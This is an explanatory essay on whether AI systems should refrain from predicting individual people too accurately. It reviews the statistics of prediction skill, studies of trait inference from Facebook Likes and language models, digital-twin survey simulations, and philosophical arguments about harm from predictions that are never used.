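# Should AI Systems Refrain from Predicting Individual People Too Accurately?

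## What it means to predict one person accurately

A person-level prediction is a forecast or inference about one identified person that draws on information about that person. People make these predictions routinely, as when a barista starts a regular's usual order or a parole board guesses whether a prisoner will reoffend. Computers make them in bulk from questionnaires, medical files and digital traces, which are the records left by ordinary use of technology, such as likes, posts, purchases and locations. Large language models have widened the range of possible predictions, because a general-purpose model can use an account of someone's life to guess how that person would answer a question nobody has yet asked.

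Most of the argument about predicting individual people concerns how the predictions are used, such as when lenders reject applicants or judges lengthen sentences because of them. A narrower question is whether an accurate prediction of a particular person harms or wrongs that person even if nobody acts on it, and whether AI systems should therefore refrain from making it. People disagree about this partly because "predict" covers several different activities and "accurately" is even more ambiguous.

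### Traits, acts and groups

Some predictions are about facts that are already true. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and then had a language model answer survey questions as each of them would. If a participant mentions being in school, the model can infer that this person probably has no supervisor at work, even if the interview never covered it. Other predictions are about future acts, such as a vote or a resignation. The difference hardly matters mathematically. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats every probability as the output of a prediction method, and the event need not be in the future as long as the predictor has no access to the answer.

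For the ethics it matters more. An inferred trait is already true or false, so the person can in principle show that the inference is wrong. Nobody can do that with a forecast on the day someone makes it. The law professor Daniel Solove, in an essay for his training company TeachPrivacy, calls this the unfalsifiability problem, one of four that he and Hideyuki Matsumi find in algorithmic predictions of human behaviour. Secrecy pulls the other way. A person can be hiding an illness but cannot be hiding next year's vote, since there is not yet a vote to hide. (The line blurs in practice. A good forecast that someone will resign next month gives away a lot about how she feels about her job today.)

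People also easily mistake a group's risk for the risk of one of its members. In 2013 Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The statistician Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, thinks the figure came from a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. That figure describes a group, and Dawid asks whether anyone was right to read it as Jolie's own risk. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, define a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, which may be unobservable. An average of 30% could mean that everyone in the group runs a 30% risk, or that three in ten are certain to fall ill and the rest are safe.

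The defendant in *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016) argued that the trial court had denied him an individualized sentence by using a risk score based on other people's reoffending. According to Solove's TeachPrivacy essay, the state's Supreme Court rejected this argument because the trial judge still made the final decision.

### Why a high score can mean nothing

Suppose a woman goes to work on 90% of weekdays. A forecaster who says "she will go" every morning is right 90% of the time, and needs to know nothing about her, since most people with jobs go to work on most weekdays. That forecast is a baseline: a simple forecast that does without the person's own history and relies, for instance, on the group average or on demographics such as age and sex. Skill is how much a prediction improves on the baseline. One common way to express it is as the share of the baseline's errors that the better forecast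 removes:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{1 - \text{baseline accuracy}}$$

A second forecaster has the woman's calendar. She stays home on 10 of 100 weekdays. The forecaster identifies 6 of those days and wrongly predicts that she will stay home on 2 others, so 94 forecasts are correct. Accuracy rises by only 4 percentage points, from 90% to 94%, but the skill is 0.04/0.10, or 40%.

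Accuracy needs more careful interpretation when the event being predicted is rare. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" by Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, 96.6% of which were correct. In 1884, two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley's skill is therefore below zero by the formula above.

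Yet Finley had foreseen 28 of the 51 tornadoes, far more than luck would explain. Gilbert therefore counted only the hits beyond those expected by chance. If Finley's 100 tornado warnings had been issued at random, about 1.8 would have been hits (100 × 51 ÷ 2,803). Gilbert subtracted those from the 28 hits and from the 123 occasions when a tornado was forecast, occurred, or both, which left 26.2 out of 121.2, or 22%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure the same year and got 52%. Many of the events that others most want to predict about a particular person, such as a violent crime or a suicide attempt, are similarly rare. Nobody can judge a claim to predict such events "with 97% accuracy" without knowing the baseline.

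Accuracy also has an upper limit, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. Test-retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again later, and researchers use it as a practical ceiling on prediction. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues repeated 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks. Guessing the most common answer for everybody scored 59.3%, about 20 points below that ceiling, and the best of the prompted simulations, at 72.8%, closed two-thirds of the gap. Some published figures are already ratios to the ceiling. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% from an earlier version of the same study means 85% of the participants' own consistency. For someone who repeats 80% of her answers, that means matching 68% of them.

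A person's own consistency is only a practical ceiling on how accurately they can be predicted. If the woman with 90% attendance is absent at random, she does the same thing on any two weekdays about 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), yet a forecast that she will go is right on 90% of days. A forecaster who knows someone's settled tendency can be right more often than that person repeats their own behavior, because a retest is affected by random variation on two occasions and a forecast by variation on only one.

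### Whether a single event has a probability of its own

All these scores come from many forecasts, whereas "predicting one person too accurately" sounds like a fault in a single forecast. In an example from Dawid, an insurer wants to know the risk that a man called Sam will die within the next 12 months. The insurer can use the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, or among those who also share his smoking and drinking habits, and each choice gives a different number. Adding more detail does not solve this difficulty, known as the reference-class problem, because the matching group shrinks until it contains only Sam, whose outcome is not yet known.

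Even plentiful data may not settle one person's probability of an outcome. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to sit a statistics exam. We could estimate his chance of failing from his failure rate across all his other exams, or from every other student's failure rate in statistics. Both estimates are sensible, but they will usually differ.

Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a defect of the theory that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival theories have versions of it, including the theory that a probability is a degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a related objection to Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors read individual probabilities as degrees of belief. Devanesan argues that doctors would still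 have the hard task of deciding which objective considerations ought to count.

Dawid goes further and says of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!" We can only check a long run of forecasts, for example by seeing whether it rained on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gave a 30% chance. Statisticians call this calibration, and it is a weak test. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who announces 50% each evening passes, and so does one who announces 0% or 100% and is always right. The two forecasters differ in the information they use, and Dawid concludes that an individual risk is always relative to an information base.

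Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, accept that nobody can know an individual probability, but they show that two forecasters who share the same data cannot go on disagreeing about large numbers of people. If their models give clearly different risks to much of a population, the forecasters can take, for example, the people to whom the first model gives the higher risk and count how many had the outcome. The models imply different averages for that group, so at least one is wrong, and the forecasters can correct it and repeat the comparison. Each correction lowers one model's squared error, so the process soon stops, with the two models giving similar risks to nearly everyone.

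Roth and colleagues ask what to tell Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people on whom the models still differ. They answer that such people are few enough to get extra human attention or the benefit of the doubt. They also say that the procedure guarantees agreement between the models without guaranteeing that the models are right. For example, if it rains on half of all days, no one could tell from a record of rain whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or the wet days were all fixed in advance at random.

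Höltgen is less worried, arguing that the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem" because one can choose a method that promises to be calibrated on the cases one cares about. This works for an insurer, who cares about the total, but is less useful to Sam, whose concern is a single case.

"Too accurately" has to refer to the skill of a method, measured over a run of cases and with given information. It cannot mean "too close to Sam's true probability", because if Dawid is right there is no such number, and if he is wrong there is still no way to measure the distance to it. The cases can come from one life when the prediction is about a habit, like the woman's weekdays, but they have to come from other people when it is about something that happens once. The most defensible reading of the phrase is that a method, using what it has on the person, beats the baseline by a wide margin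 and comes near the practical ceiling. Deciding when that margin is too wide is a moral question.

Because predictions depend on information, a rule could limit their accuracy by limiting the information a forecaster may use. Dawid observes that a forecaster may choose to use only a few simple characteristics, and that a statute could specify which ones. His reason is reliability, but the same restriction would also limit how accurately anyone could predict a person.

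### A prediction that nobody uses

Mere prediction is a prediction about one person that meets the no-action condition, which requires that no human or machine ever treats anyone differently because of the prediction and that the person never learns of it. A system may still compute and store the prediction, and an engineer may read it and form an opinion, as long as that opinion doesn't change how she behaves.

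If nobody acts on a prediction, most of what people complain about disappears. No bank refuses a loan, no shop raises a price for a customer who looks likely to pay it, and no police officer makes an arrest. This also rules out manipulation, since choosing the message most likely to move someone means acting on a prediction of his response. Of the four problems in Solove's TeachPrivacy essay, three arise only when someone acts. Predictions can tie people to their past, they can fulfil themselves, and a pre-emptive intervention can destroy the evidence of whether the forecast was right. Only unfalsifiability remains, and it is milder because, when nobody interferes, the event will eventually show whether the prediction was right.

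The benefits also disappear if a prediction is never shared. Angelina Jolie had preventive surgery after her doctors told her their estimate of her cancer risk, which could not have helped her if they had kept it to themselves.

Real predictions often fail the condition, and no one can be sure that a stored prediction will keep meeting it. The condition's purpose is to isolate objections to prediction itself, which are the ones that still apply when it is met.

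### What a system could refrain from

A system could lack the ability to predict individuals well because its builders withheld the data or removed the skill through training. It could also have the ability but not use it, or make a prediction but not state it.

A system can predict what someone will do without disclosing the prediction or acting on it. For example, a chatbot might have months of a man's messages when his sister gets hold of the account and asks whether he is going to leave his wife. The chatbot can politely refuse to tell her, but it may have already worked out an answer. If it then shapes its replies to him accordingly, it is acting on the prediction as well as making it.

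Ability looks like the hardest of these to remove without harming the model's other uses. Park and colleagues ran simulations on a general-purpose model that had not been trained on other participants' answers to the target questions, and the best of them did about as well as a classifier that had. The model seems to have needed little beyond general knowledge of the world and the ability to read an interview, and most users would want to keep both.

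### Four possible answers

To harm people is to make their lives go worse. To wrong them is to breach something that one owes them, and that can happen without harm. Someone who reads a friend's diary and has forgotten it by morning has wronged the friend and may have cost her nothing. With that distinction in hand, there are four things to say about mere prediction:

1. It harms. The person's life goes worse in some respect even though nothing she experiences changes, so a defender of this answer needs an account of well-being on which that is possible.
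2. It wrongs without harming. The prediction might breach her privacy, or treat her as a mechanism when she is someone who makes up her own mind.
3. It is only a risk. An unused prediction does nothing to anyone, but files leak, and people with power over others find uses for what they hold.
4. It is unobjectionable. Anyone who came by information honestly may draw conclusions from it, and any complaint belongs with later misuse.

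The answer can depend on what is being predicted. Many people would give the fourth answer about what they will have for breakfast and the second about their sexual orientation.

The answers also call for different kinds of restraint. If prediction by itself harms or wrongs someone, the system should not make the prediction at all, even if it would keep the prediction to itself. If prediction is only a risk, the case for giving up the ability depends on how likely misuse is and on what else would be lost with the ability. If prediction is unobjectionable, a system may predict people as well as it can, and has reason to hold back only where stating the prediction or acting on it would do damage.

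## How predictable particular people are

How well software can predict a person depends mostly on what it is predicting. With enough digital traces, it can predict someone's sex or political party fairly reliably and their personality moderately well. It is much worse at predicting how they will answer an unfamiliar question, and often does no better than a guess that ignores everything about them. When researchers try to predict how a child will be doing six years later, their best models usually predict something close to the average for every child. Researchers also measure accuracy in different ways, so one team can correctly report 85% and another 3%.

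### Traits inferred from likes and friends

The best-known early evidence is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), which used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 each, along with their profile details and test results. The method, simple by today's standards, was to compress a table of 55,814 different Likes into 100 underlying dimensions and fit an ordinary regression for each trait. Given one Black and one white user, the model correctly identified which was which 95% of the time. The figure was 93% for a man and a woman, 88% for a gay man and a straight man, and 85% for a Democrat and a Republican. It was only 60% for a user whose parents had separated before the user turned 21 and one whose parents had not, compared with 50% for random guessing.

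Few of the Likes that helped predict a trait were obviously related to it. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, that were moderately more common among gay users. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell then compared a model of this kind with people who knew the user. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) measured accuracy against 86,220 volunteers' own answers to a 100-item personality questionnaire. The computer's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with those answers, compared with 0.49 for the judgments of Facebook friends. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, a press article about the study, the model needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70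 for a friend, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

Correlations are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into guesses about pairs. Pick two people at random and use the predictions to say which of them is, for example, more extraverted. If the predictions and the true scores follow a joint normal distribution (bell curves, with a straight-line relation between them), a correlation of $r$ makes that guess right with probability

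$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The computer's correlation of 0.56 corresponds to ranking 69% of pairs correctly, and the friends' correlation of 0.49 to 66%. The computer had the advantage of training on thousands of other users' Likes and self-ratings, while each friend only filled in a 10-item form.

Pooled results are weaker. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites two meta-analyses of attempts to predict the "Big Five" personality traits from social media. One found correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and the other found an average of about 0.3. Income is about as predictable as the easier personality traits. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status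 updates with a correlation of up to 0.43. The Facebook data explained 6 to 16 percentage points more of the variation in income than demographic facts alone, a comparison missing from many studies of this kind.

Someone who leaves no traces online may still be partly predictable from their friends' posts. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, studied 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most. They measured how much information past posts contain about the words a user will write next, and used this to derive an upper limit on how often an ideal algorithm could guess the next word, without building a predictor. Extrapolated to an unlimited number of friends, the limit was 64.0% with the user's and friends' posts combined, and 60.8% with the friends' posts alone. The paper's main result is the ratio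 of these two figures, which means that friends' posts alone provide 95% of the attainable accuracy, even if the user has deleted their account.

That headline omits the baseline. Posts by unrelated users already gave 51.2%, since much of what makes the next word guessable comes from the English language and the news. Friends' posts supply 9.6 of the 12.8 points above that baseline, or three-quarters. This is still a lot to know about someone who has left the platform, although guessing a person's next word is quite different from guessing their beliefs or plans.

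### What 88% means for a rare trait

Kosinski and colleagues scored predictions of yes-or-no traits by AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the trait than to a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.88 for male homosexuality means that the model scores a gay man higher than a man who isn't gay 88% of the time. It doesn't mean that the model classifies 88% of men correctly, because in real use the model isn't given pairs of men known to include exactly one gay man.

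In the sample, 4.3% of the men counted as gay because their profiles listed an interest only in men. At that rate, 1,000 men would include 43 gay men and 957 straight men. If the model's scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 allows a cut-off that correctly flags about 80% of the gay men and wrongly flags about 20% of the straight men. The model would then flag 34 gay men and 191 straight men, so about 85% of the men it flagged would be straight.

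A stricter cut-off helps, but if the model flags only the 43 highest scorers, about 17 of them are gay and 26 are still straight. It also misses 26 gay men, so it classifies 94.8% of the 1,000 men correctly, which is worse than the 95.7% it would get by calling every man straight. The AUC for sex was not much higher, at 0.93, but 62% of the users were women, so on the same assumptions about 90% of the people the model labels as women at a balanced cut-off would be women.

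The scores are still informative. A man among the 43 highest scorers has a 40% probability of being gay, compared with 4% for a man picked at random. He is still more likely to be straight, but 40% may be enough for an advertiser, or for a hostile government that doesn't mind being wrong. Kosinski and his co-authors warned that such predictions could threaten someone's freedom or life even when they are incorrect.

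### What language models infer from writing

A regression on Likes has to be trained on thousands of people whose traits are known. A language model doesn't need that extra training because it has already learned a lot about which people write which things. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including age, income and location. In one of their illustrations, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

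GPT-4's first guess about Reddit users was correct 84.6% of the time, according to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023). It cost about a hundredth as much as human labelling and took less than a hundredth of the time. A guess counted as correct if it matched the label the researchers had assigned after reading the user's profile, with the help of a search engine in hard cases. They did not ask the users whether the labels were right. The score therefore measures how well GPT-4 reproduces what a careful human reader can work out, on forums the researchers picked because people tend to reveal such information there.

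In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how well a language model could infer people's age, gender and country from their ChatGPT histories. They collected the complete histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported these facts themselves. After removing messages that a filter had flagged for stating the facts outright, they gave the rest to Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights. Its F1 scores, which penalize both wrong labels and missed cases and have a maximum of 1, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the information the model needed to infer country and gender.

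The model's mistakes were systematic. It labelled half of the women as men, largely because it treated technical questions as a sign of a male user, and it placed no user aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It put about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. Much of this "individual" prediction is a guess about groups, so it works only for people who are typical of their group. A related problem is that models infer more about a person than the evidence supports. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) introduces a measure of this and applies it to 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

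*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are usually better at inferring people's attributes than smaller ones from the same family, but size is a poor guide across families. For instance, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters beat Qwen 3 with 14 billion.

Personality seems to be harder to infer from writing than age or nationality. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) used Facebook posts from myPersonality, which also supplied the data on Likes. They had GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user would. The models did not consistently do better with a user's posts than without them. They did best on people with scores near the middle of the range, and often guessed near the middle for people with very high or very low scores too.

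This is consistent with the finding that a simple regression can predict personality from Facebook Likes. The regression was fitted to the questionnaire results of thousands of other users, so it could learn which Likes matter. The language models had to infer what matters without such results.

### Answers to new questions

A digital twin is a language model given one real person's data so that it answers as that person would. The best-known example is the interview-based simulations by Park and colleagues. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that these simulations reached 83% of the participants' own consistency on survey questions, or 86% when the model had survey answers as well as the interview. On economic games, in which people make choices about money, they reached only 66%.

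Outsiders cannot easily check those simulations, because the interviews are not public. Most later work therefore uses Twin-2K-500, an open dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered about 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. According to *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), the dataset's designers set aside 88 questions from 17 tasks for testing. The designers' own digital twins of the participants scored about 72% on those questions, which is 88% of the participants' consistency when they answered the same questions twice.

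*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test so far. The researchers, mostly at Columbia University, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether participants would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each person's digital twin ran on GPT-4.1 and had that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy is one minus the difference between the twin's answer and the person's, with the difference measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833.

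| What the model had about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means little by itself, because random answers score 0.629. Participants spent an average of almost two and a half hours answering the 500 questions, and using their full data instead of demographics alone raised accuracy by 0.002. That removed 0.8% of the remaining error (0.002 ÷ 0.254), a gain too small for Peng and colleagues to distinguish from chance.

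The correlation rose more than the accuracy did. Two people with similar demographics might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics may answer 3 for both, while twins given the full data may answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, so accuracy hasn't changed, but the twins now put the two people in the right order. Even so, at a correlation of 0.20, twins would order only about 56 in 100 pairs of people correctly.

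Perhaps people are just too erratic for anyone to do better. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this by splitting each answer into three parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{average answer to the question} + \text{stable personal deviation} + \text{noise}$$

A person's stable deviation is the part of their difference from the average that stays the same from one occasion to the next. Ahn and colleagues estimated its size using Twin-2K-500, whose participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variation in personal deviations, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise. The twins' predictions accounted for only about 5% of the variation, which left nearly all of the stable part unpredicted.

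About a tenth of the stable part comes from some people tending to give higher answers than others across all questions. The rest is specific to particular questions and consists of individual likes and opinions, such as liking jazz and disliking cilantro. A general description of a person contains few of these. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, whereas the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

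Ahn and his co-authors also compared twins with a baseline that uses no personal information, the average answer that other participants gave to the same question. This average beat the language models in all four of their datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100, though the comparison is slightly unfair to the twins because most of them hadn't seen anyone's answers to those questions. The twins did contain some information about individuals. When the researchers assigned each twin's predictions to a different participant in the Columbia data, the share of personal variation explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing.

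Other teams found similar results with other models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reran the Twin-2K-500 test with several open models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 72%, and most correlations on single questions were below 0.30. Several of the twins also made more sensible choices than people do. In a scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused it, depending on the model. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins can reproduce the average result of an experiment while showing little about which participants differ from it.

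The German twins are an exception. Kinzinger and Hartmann built them from 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for four decades, and tested three open models on 183 held-back questions. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.59. That correlation corresponds to about 70 correct pairs in 100, about as good as the Facebook model's judgments of personality. On HugAgent, a 2025 benchmark for predicting how a particular person reasons, accuracy on new situations was 68.6%, while people were consistent with themselves 85.7% of the time.

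### How lives turn out

A survey answer takes seconds and depends almost entirely on the person giving it, but what happens to someone over several years also depends on employers, partners, illness and luck.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families. They had data from a study that had followed the children since birth. None of the entries was very accurate, and the best only modestly outperformed a regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

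Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from school suspensions to household income, in case the six outcomes were unrepresentative. They had over 15,000 variables on 2,121 families, covering birth to age 9, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. These were conventional machine-learning models, not language models.

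They measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the squared error that a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. This is the skill formula with squared errors in place of wrong answers. The median $R^2$ was 0.03. For a numerical outcome, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, or roughly 56 correct pairs in 100. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

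Cantrell and colleagues define "skill" as the gain in $R^2$ over a regression with a single, automatically chosen variable. The median gain was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median $R^2$ was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06.

The complex models predicted height at age 15 with an $R^2$ of 0.62, which was 0.29 higher than a simple regression that used only the child's sex. Adding the child's height percentile at age 9 to the simple regression raised its $R^2$ to 0.62 as well. The other highly predictable outcomes were similarly unsurprising, and included body weight, household income and whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other parent.

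A sample of 2,121 families is small for so many variables, and newer methods or government registers covering whole populations may predict more accurately. But more data doesn't always help. Cantrell and her co-authors cite a Dutch comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large register did, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

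### Why the results diverge

Part of the difference is real, because a trait such as extraversion affects thousands of small acts, and the chance influences on each act tend to cancel out when a model combines them. A single event can't be averaged in this way. Among the life outcomes, too, scales that combine several questions had a median $R^2$ of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the other outcomes. The lack of averaging may also explain why Kosinski and colleagues predicted life satisfaction so poorly, with a correlation of 0.17. They suggest that a person's answer depends partly on their mood that day, while Likes accumulate over a long period.

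Other differences come from the choice of metric. Suppose a survey asks people to rate pizza and dental surgery from 1 to 7. A twin that answers 6 and 1 for everybody will match the pattern of nearly every participant's answers without using any information about them individually. It will therefore score well on correlations across questions, which Peng and colleagues point out is how Park's team calculated theirs. The Columbia team instead compared people on one question at a time, so a twin gets no credit for predicting the same answer for everyone.

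Few researchers guard against the problem. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models as stand-ins for people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of those six reported the average-answer baseline.

Dividing accuracy by test-retest consistency raises the numbers further. In Park's study, guessing the most common answer for everyone already scores 75% after the division (59.3 ÷ 79.5). A twin that reaches "85% of human consistency" has therefore closed less than half the gap between that guess, which ignores the person, and 100%. Low retest consistency can also make a weak prediction look strong. The Likes model predicted openness to experience with a correlation of 0.43, which is close to the questionnaire's own retest correlation of 0.50 partly because the questionnaire was unreliable.

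If "too accurately" means beating the baseline by a wide margin and coming near the ceiling, inferring sex or ethnicity from Likes qualifies, but most digital twins fall far short of that standard.

Leakage can also inflate results. It happens when a model's training data includes the test material or something close to it. The Columbia twins reproduced the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. A model trained on the psychology literature can give the published result without simulating anyone.

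Something similar to leakage, but milder, probably explains much of the gap between the German twins and the Columbia ones. The German models used hundreds of a person's answers about work, family and household to predict more of that person's answers from the same panel. The Columbia twins were tested on new studies, often on topics their data didn't cover. Results within Twin-2K-500 fit this explanation. The question-specific views that the twins recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation in personal deviations on questions about government policies, and 0.4% on the other questions. When Zhang and Ma predicted personality answers, a small set of relevant facts worked nearly as well as all the data they had.

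### Newer models and company claims

Better models have not yet solved these problems. When Peng and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro, the twins did not improve overall. By the stricter measure of Ahn and colleagues, GPT-4.1 explained 4.4% of the personal variation in the Columbia data, and the other models explained between 2.2% and 3.4%. Training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers made its answers about as varied as those of real people, but it recovered less than half as much as before about which person would give which answer. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

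Ahn's team fitted an ordinary regression to the records that the twins had used, training it on other participants' answers to the same questions. It explained 9% of the personal variation in the Columbia data and 15% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models did. The records therefore contain more about each person than the twins extract from them. But 15% is far below the 61% that is stable, and closing the rest of the gap will probably take different records. Years of someone's messages to a chatbot might provide them, because people tell chatbots what they think about particular things, whereas the surveys behind most twins mainly covered what kind of person someone is.

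Companies are entering this field before the question is settled. Simile, a startup that grew out of Park's research, raised $100 million in February 2026, and Peng and colleagues count it among a growing number of such firms, some valued at around $1 billion. Customers cannot judge the accuracy these companies claim without knowing the baseline, whether the figure is a ratio to human consistency, and whether the test questions were new to the model.

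Most of these firms sell simulated panels for market research, where the customer wants to know what a group will say on average. A firm's claim to forecast that average accurately can be true even if its model has almost no information about any one member of the group. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an industry benchmark in which accuracy fell as the target group became narrower.

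## Whether an unused prediction can harm someone

In Krzysztof Kieślowski's film *Three Colors: Red* (1994), a retired judge listens in on the phone calls of nearly all his neighbors. He records nothing and tells nobody. A young model, Valentine, finds out and goes to warn one neighbor, but decides to keep quiet when she sees his wife and daughter at home. In an essay for The Point, Lowry Pressly considers the story up to this scene and asks why the eavesdropping was bad for the neighbors when it hadn't yet affected them.

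The simplest argument that mere prediction harms people starts from someone like the judge:

1. An undetected watcher harms the people he watches, even if he tells nobody and does nothing with what he learns.
2. Whatever makes undetected watching harmful is also present when a program makes a mere prediction about someone.
3. So mere prediction harms people.

Plenty of people would reject the argument at its first step. Gerald Foos, a motel owner who spied on his guests and became the subject of a book by Gay Talese, insisted that he was harmless because the guests didn't know. The philosopher David Boonin (2017) disagrees, and disputes the adage that what you don't know can't hurt you. *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009) defends a bolder position than Foos needed, which is that covert watching isn't even wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicizes it. (The same paper recommends severe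 punishment for voyeurs who get caught, because discovery can do grave harm.)

### Being worse off without noticing

On the comparative account of harm, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Suppose a phone company's software correctly predicts that a customer will leave her job in the spring, and nobody ever reads the file. Everything else in her life would have been the same without the prediction, so she is worse off only if the prediction's existence makes her worse off. Whether that is possible depends on what makes a life go well.

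On experience-based accounts, only a person's experiences make her life go better or worse. The customer's experiences are the same with or without the prediction, so on this view it hasn't harmed her, and the judge hasn't harmed his neighbors. Techdirt's *Chicago Law Professor Claims No Privacy In Your Emails* (2013), a hostile article, attributes to the US congressman Mike Rogers the similar view that nobody has violated your privacy if you don't know about it.

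Thomas Nagel gave the standard reply in his essay *Death* (1970). If a man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, that is a misfortune for him even if he never suffers from it. Nagel argues that finding out would upset the man because being betrayed is already bad. Pressly makes the same point about snooping, and adds that if feeling violated were the only harm, there would be nothing to feel violated about.

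This is a good reason to think that unnoticed events can harm people, but a weaker reason to think that predictions can. The betrayed man cares about his friendships, which are not what he thinks they are. The customer has no such relationship with the phone company's software.

A person may still have a preference about a prediction that is never used. On desire-based accounts, a life goes worse when something the person wants to be true is false, whether or not the person finds out. Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why such accounts need a limit. In his example, you meet a stranger who is ill and hope she recovers. Years later she does, but you never hear of it, and it's hard to believe that your life has gone better as a result. A common solution is to count only desires about one's own life. The wish that no company should know when you are about to quit your job would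 still count, because it is clearly about your own life.

It also matters why she wants this. In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008), Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge, distinguished two interests in concealing personal information. One is instrumental: people fear that others will use the information. The other is a pure interest in concealment, which Posner illustrates with the embarrassment most people feel when strangers see them naked, even if it has no practical consequences. Since nobody uses a mere prediction, it can frustrate the customer's desire only if she objects to the knowledge itself.

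There isn't much evidence on how common that objection is. In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) surveyed 400 college and university students about AI systems that infer personal data to find likely dropouts or the best job candidates. When the data were demographics or personality traits, students expected stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, but were much less inclined to see the data as inherently private. That suggests they wanted such data kept private mostly to prevent those harms. However, the survey described systems that were making decisions about people, so it didn't measure reactions to unused predictions.

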